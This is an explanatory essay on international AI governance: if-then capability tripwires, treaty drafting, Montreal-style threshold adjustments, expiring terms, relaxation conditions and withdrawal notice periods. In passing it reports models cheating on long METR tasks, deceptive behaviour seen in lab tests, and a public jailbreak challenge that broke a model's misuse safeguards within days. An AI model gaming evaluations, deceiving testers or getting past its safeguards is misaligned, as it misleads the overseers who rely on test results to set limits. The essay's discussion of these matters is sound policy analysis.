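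In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire, or the capability that triggers the commitment, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who would have more than a 10% chance of success with the model's help. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must make theft by terrorists highly unlikely. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even store it.

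Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the experiment would mean asking amateurs to build such a weapon. Evaluators could give volunteers similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute and compare those who have AI's help with those who don't. Most actual tests are much simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology. They are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by leaving a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest the tripwire is near, before there is proof that a model has crossed it.

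The results also depend on who runs the tests and how. A tester who makes little effort may miss an ability that better prompting would reveal, and a model that saw similar questions in training can look more capable than it is. Companies have mostly tested their own models. Karnofsky thinks the system will need qualified outside auditors and regulation to succeed in the long run.

If-then commitments, like the conditional promises between a believer and a sceptic, can appeal to people who disagree about when AI capabilities will arrive, because the sceptic expects the commitments to require little more than testing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later outlined six capabilities that might justify such commitments.

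### What happened to the companies' commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the EU draw on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or said they couldn't rule out that more testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

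The companies' thresholds don't always cover a model's use inside the company. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model publicly without suitable safeguards if it crosses a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. But a model that automates AI research could speed up progress even if no one outside the company uses it.

Anthropic's experience gives the best evidence of how if-then commitments work in practice. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says its policy led it to develop better safeguards. In February 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high.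 Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But Anthropic was itself unsure what the evidence showed, which weakened the case for action, and governments moved slowly. An international agreement with a similar trigger could have the same problem, because a government that doesn't want limits can dispute an ambiguous result.

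The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready in time. Firstpost reports that the company dropped that commitment in the February revision, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky had expected this kind of pressure and suggested an escape clause for a company about to be overtaken by a less careful rival. Such a clause makes the commitment easier to accept but weakens it when competition is fiercest.

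A company can also rewrite its promises on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than three years after version 1.0. Governments would find it harder to abandon a treaty threshold unnoticed.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that standards have already slipped. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and developers have continued development. A threshold from 2020 may have been crude, since a deceptive answer in a laboratory test isn't a catastrophe, but people who have grown used to a behaviour are also poor judges of whether it should have been a warning.

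### Treaty texts prepared for a crisis

The Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, describes a possible institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text doesn't name the capabilities, specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or oblige states to do anything once they meet. If states used the meeting to begin negotiating a treaty, limits might follow only years later.

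Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis may make agreement possible, and they want governments to have draft treaties ready for that moment. They point to a US-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The draft existed years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

They recommend that governments settle a draft's scope, main obligations, wording and outlines of enforcement in advance. The draft should have separate modules, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis, and should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

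A ready text saves drafting time but little else, since a treaty can still take years to enter into force after it is adopted. The Kigali Amendment did so in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. Wilkinson and colleagues would also leave the hard questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. That makes drafting easier in calm times, but governments would then have to settle the hardest questions during a crisis.

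Other preparations could work without a treaty. Governments could agree on red lines, and a breach could activate a narrow procedure, such as sharing threat reports when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Existing organisations could also act under their own mandates. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want each government to have emergency powers that switch on automatically under defined conditions, with courts to prevent misuse. Officials could then demand data from companies quickly and impose temporary restrictions. If the United States, China and a few other countries passed matching laws, the same event could trigger restrictions in all of them within weeks. Each government would still have to trust the others to enforce theirs.

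### When the warning is too short

AI capabilities can grow a great deal between tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, so in February Opus 4.6 was already within about one doubling of that level. With annual tests, a model could easily cross a tripwire long before anyone detected it.

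The strongest models may also be missing from METR's published time horizons, which cover only models that are already public, and not all of those. In October METR still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, according to Metavert. A trigger that depends on published results would therefore go off late.

The measurements can be misleading, especially on the long tasks that matter most. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. An agreement that relied on unreviewed scores could impose limits because a model had cheated.

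Even a perfect test is useless if the parties need longer to respond than the warning allows. Let H_D be the time horizon at which a capability becomes dangerous, and d the doubling time of horizons. D is the delay before the parties learn that a model has crossed the trigger, and R is the time they need to respond. The trigger must then be no higher than

H_T = H_D / 2^((D + R)/d)

Suppose the parties fear AI that can do tasks lasting a working month, or 167 hours. They test every three months, and each evaluation takes two weeks, so they may learn that AI has crossed a trigger up to 105 days late. METR's fit in October put the doubling time for task length at about 129 days, with an uncertainty range of 104 to 158. The table shows the highest trigger that would still leave enough time to respond.

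| Response once the parties know | Time needed | Trigger if d is 104 days | Trigger if d is 129 days | Trigger if d is 158 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits already agreed switch on automatically | 1 month | 68 hours | 81 hours | 92 hours |
| Parties revise an existing treaty | 12 months | 7 hours | 13 hours | 21 hours |
| Governments negotiate a new treaty and set up inspections | 5 years | 2 seconds | 19 seconds | 2 minutes |

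Governments that consider month-long AI tasks dangerous would need a trigger that leaves them enough time to respond. If they start negotiating only once the trigger is met, it must be set at tasks that take a person 19 seconds, a level models passed years ago. If they already have a treaty that takes a year to revise, the trigger is 13 hours. That is just above METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had passed it by May 2026, so even this later trigger would already have been met.

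An agreement could impose limits automatically once a model can complete tasks that take people 81 hours. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so someone would first have to build longer tests. If progress became twice as fast after a model reached 81 hours, models would reach 167 hours in about 67 days, possibly before the parties had seen the test result.

The example is only illustrative, since nobody knows which time horizon is dangerous, but it suggests that preparation helps most by shortening the response time. Cutting that time from a year to a month raises the trigger threshold about sixfold, so the parties can wait much longer before restricting anything. Testing models inside companies every month would also help, as would using several triggers, such as serious incidents and the share of research that AI leads. More triggers mean more false alarms,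 so limits that take effect automatically should lapse soon unless the parties confirm them.

### How limits are revised

Governments often prefer agreements that expire. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, attributes this to the fact that states may not know how an agreement will divide its benefits until they have operated under it. A state that fears being locked into a bad deal may refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement. A fixed term followed by renegotiation limits that state's losses and lets the parties divide the gains again once they know more.

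Suppose an agreement is equally likely to benefit a government by 5 points a year or harm it by 3. If the government must stay for 20 years, it can expect to gain 20 points on average but could lose 60. If it can leave after five years should the agreement turn out badly, it can expect to gain 42.5 points and would lose at most 15. A cautious government might reject the 20-year commitment but accept the agreement that lets it leave after five.

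The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep prices up (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand, so they settled on a limited term. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. Cooperation lasted about 25 years because countries could renegotiate the terms each time an agreement ended.

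China's position on AI resembles that of the African coffee producers. China would still object to second place under a fixed-term agreement, but five years in that position would be easier to accept than a permanent one.

Wider evidence supports the argument. Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. About 60% faced high uncertainty about future conditions, and more than half of the 234 had a planned end. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested a random sample of agreements statistically and found that states use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome.

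The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) initially had a 25-year term. America's European allies insisted on this limit because they worried about how the treaty would affect their security and economies, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*. In 1995, with the experience of that first term, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

This advice conflicts somewhat with the veil of uncertainty, which helps only if the rules last. But in AI the current leader is obvious, so a short agreement term probably does more to persuade the follower to join.

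Koremenos also identifies noise, meaning changes that have nothing to do with the agreement, as a reason not to plan for renegotiation. If AI progress slowed after governments capped computing power, they might not know whether the cap, a shortage of chips or a technical obstacle had caused the slowdown. They would then learn little before the renegotiation. Evaluators with access to companies' research could reduce the noise by tracing the source of each improvement.

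### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Waiting for a treaty to expire is too slow if its limits turn out to be wrong in the first year. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. The procedure has four steps:

1. At least every four years, the parties assess their limits against the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year.
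2. The secretariat sends out any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every party, normally six months after they receive official notice of it.

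The parties used this procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Some changes were tiny. In 1995, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on a group of substitute chemicals. Other changes were drastic, requiring richer countries to cut their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by three-quarters from 1994 and to end all but essential uses from 1996.

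An AI agreement could use the same method to change a compute threshold. Then no single party could block the change, as one party can under the Council of Europe's convention. The UN's scientific panel could supply the assessments. The panel is barred from recommending policies, but it would not need to, because the parties would decide how to act on its findings.

The Montreal timetable is too slow for AI. A change takes at least a year from proposal to effect. If training efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold that was right when proposed would be three times too high a year later. In the four years between assessments, METR's time horizons would double about 11 times. An AI agreement would need assessments at least once a year, and someone with the power to act between them, such as the technical body that Scher and colleagues would allow to change thresholds.

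The procedure also applies only to limits on chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which governments must ratify. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise lower a cap on training quickly but might need years to cover something the drafters had left out, such as the use of existing models for research. Drafters could reduce this risk by listing more activities at the start and setting loose limits on the ones that seem harmless.

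Voting would be the hardest part to copy. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on frontier AI. Negotiators could require a majority of the states that have frontier developers and a majority of those that don't. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto.

### How limits end

Most proposals to restrict AI assume that the restrictions will eventually end, but few explain how the parties would decide when to end them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this question for a cap on the computation used in training. NATO's members and China would sign the agreement, while some countries outside it could still develop advanced AI, though less well. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and expects the parties to raise the cap in several steps.

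Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty becomes void. They mostly specify how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied party can leave.

| Treaty | Planned duration | How a party can leave | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
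| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, later indefinite | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | North Korea in 2003, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | None |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | None |
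| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 12 months' notice, not during a war | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | After three years, with one year's notice | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | After four years, with one year's notice | None |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but its Article X requires three.)

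Under the general law of treaties, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause can still end it if they all agree, and in rare cases one party can leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a party might be able to leave on that ground if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

Finke judges possible conditions by accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. An accurate condition is met only when AI development has become safe enough, even if companies try to meet its wording but not its purpose. The condition should also leave governments enough sovereignty that they don't feel driven to cheat, and everyone should be able to tell whether the parties have met it. It helps if earlier treaties have used something similar.

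| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
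| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limits is easy to check but doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is by then. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development. A period without serious incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limits is safe, because models under a cap may be safe when much stronger ones are not. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause incidents deliberately.

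Progress in safety scores highest on accuracy but is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts for the probability of catastrophe, but governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the council. They could instead ask whether researchers had solved a list of specific open problems. Finke doesn't think any of the proposed tests would be enough on its own.

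In one test of safeguards against misuse, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. The model's developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. If an agreement had required only the first result, the parties would have loosened their limits because of a safeguard that failed soon afterwards.

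Finke therefore recommends that governments impose the limits first and define the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would last five years. At the start, the parties would create an organisation to propose these conditions, which would cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

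The idea comes from the ozone treaties. A 1985 framework convention committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke reverses the order, putting binding limits first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was depleted. This suits governments with different forecasts, since they can postpone the argument about when AI will be safe until they have several years of evidence.

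The main weakness is that extending the limits requires agreement, so a government that wanted to resume the race could let them lapse by refusing. That could happen just as the danger was greatest, with companies ready to use five years of new chips. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase. The limits could instead stay in force until the parties agree to loosen them, but fewer governments would sign such an agreement.

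### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a party leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members could lose their lead if they were still bound by the limit when that data centre was ready.

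The fastest plan for a data centre of about a gigawatt, the scale of today's largest, allows 12 months for construction. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke uses the shorter time, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond when construction ended.

If B is the rival's construction time and δ the time before members notice it, the notice period can be at most

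B − δ

A four-month notice period is therefore short enough only if members detect the site immediately. If detection took a month, the notice period would have to fall to three months. It could be longer if members tracked chips well enough to detect a project before construction began.

A four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. But it is long for AI, because the length of task that models can complete nearly doubles in that time at the current rate measured by METR.

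Other members would prefer longer notice, because it gives them time to change the departing government's mind or prepare for its absence. A right to leave can also provide a pretext. Many states still don't accept North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as valid. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined.

Revising a limit should be faster than leaving the agreement. If a revision takes 12 months, as under the Montreal Protocol, and leaving takes four, a government that finds the limit badly wrong has a reason to leave instead of asking for a change. Negotiators could avoid this by allowing emergency revisions within, say, two months, and requiring a government to request one before it gives notice of withdrawal.

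### Matching clauses to forecast errors

Each of these clauses protects against a different mistake, and each leaves a gap.

| Clause | Forecast error it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that start at a capability threshold | The dangerous capability arrives much later than feared, or never | Capability jumps between tests, or a company hides it |
| Treaty text drafted in advance | Governments need an agreement years sooner than they expected | Ratification and inspections still take time |
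| Regular assessments and adjustments | AI progresses faster or slower than the limit assumed | The revision arrives too late, or a major power blocks it |
| Fixed term with renegotiation | Governments misjudge who will gain from the agreement | One party lets the limits lapse at a dangerous moment |
| Relaxation conditions | Safety research succeeds sooner than expected, or the danger proves smaller | Developers satisfy the wording but AI is still unsafe |
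| Withdrawal with short notice | A country outside the agreement catches up sooner than expected | A member uses the clause as a pretext to race |

None of these clauses helps if the first clear sign of a dangerous capability is the damage it does. A government that takes this possibility seriously needs some limit in force beforehand, even a loose one. It can still use the clauses to tighten that limit when tests show rapid progress, and to remove it if the danger doesn't appear.
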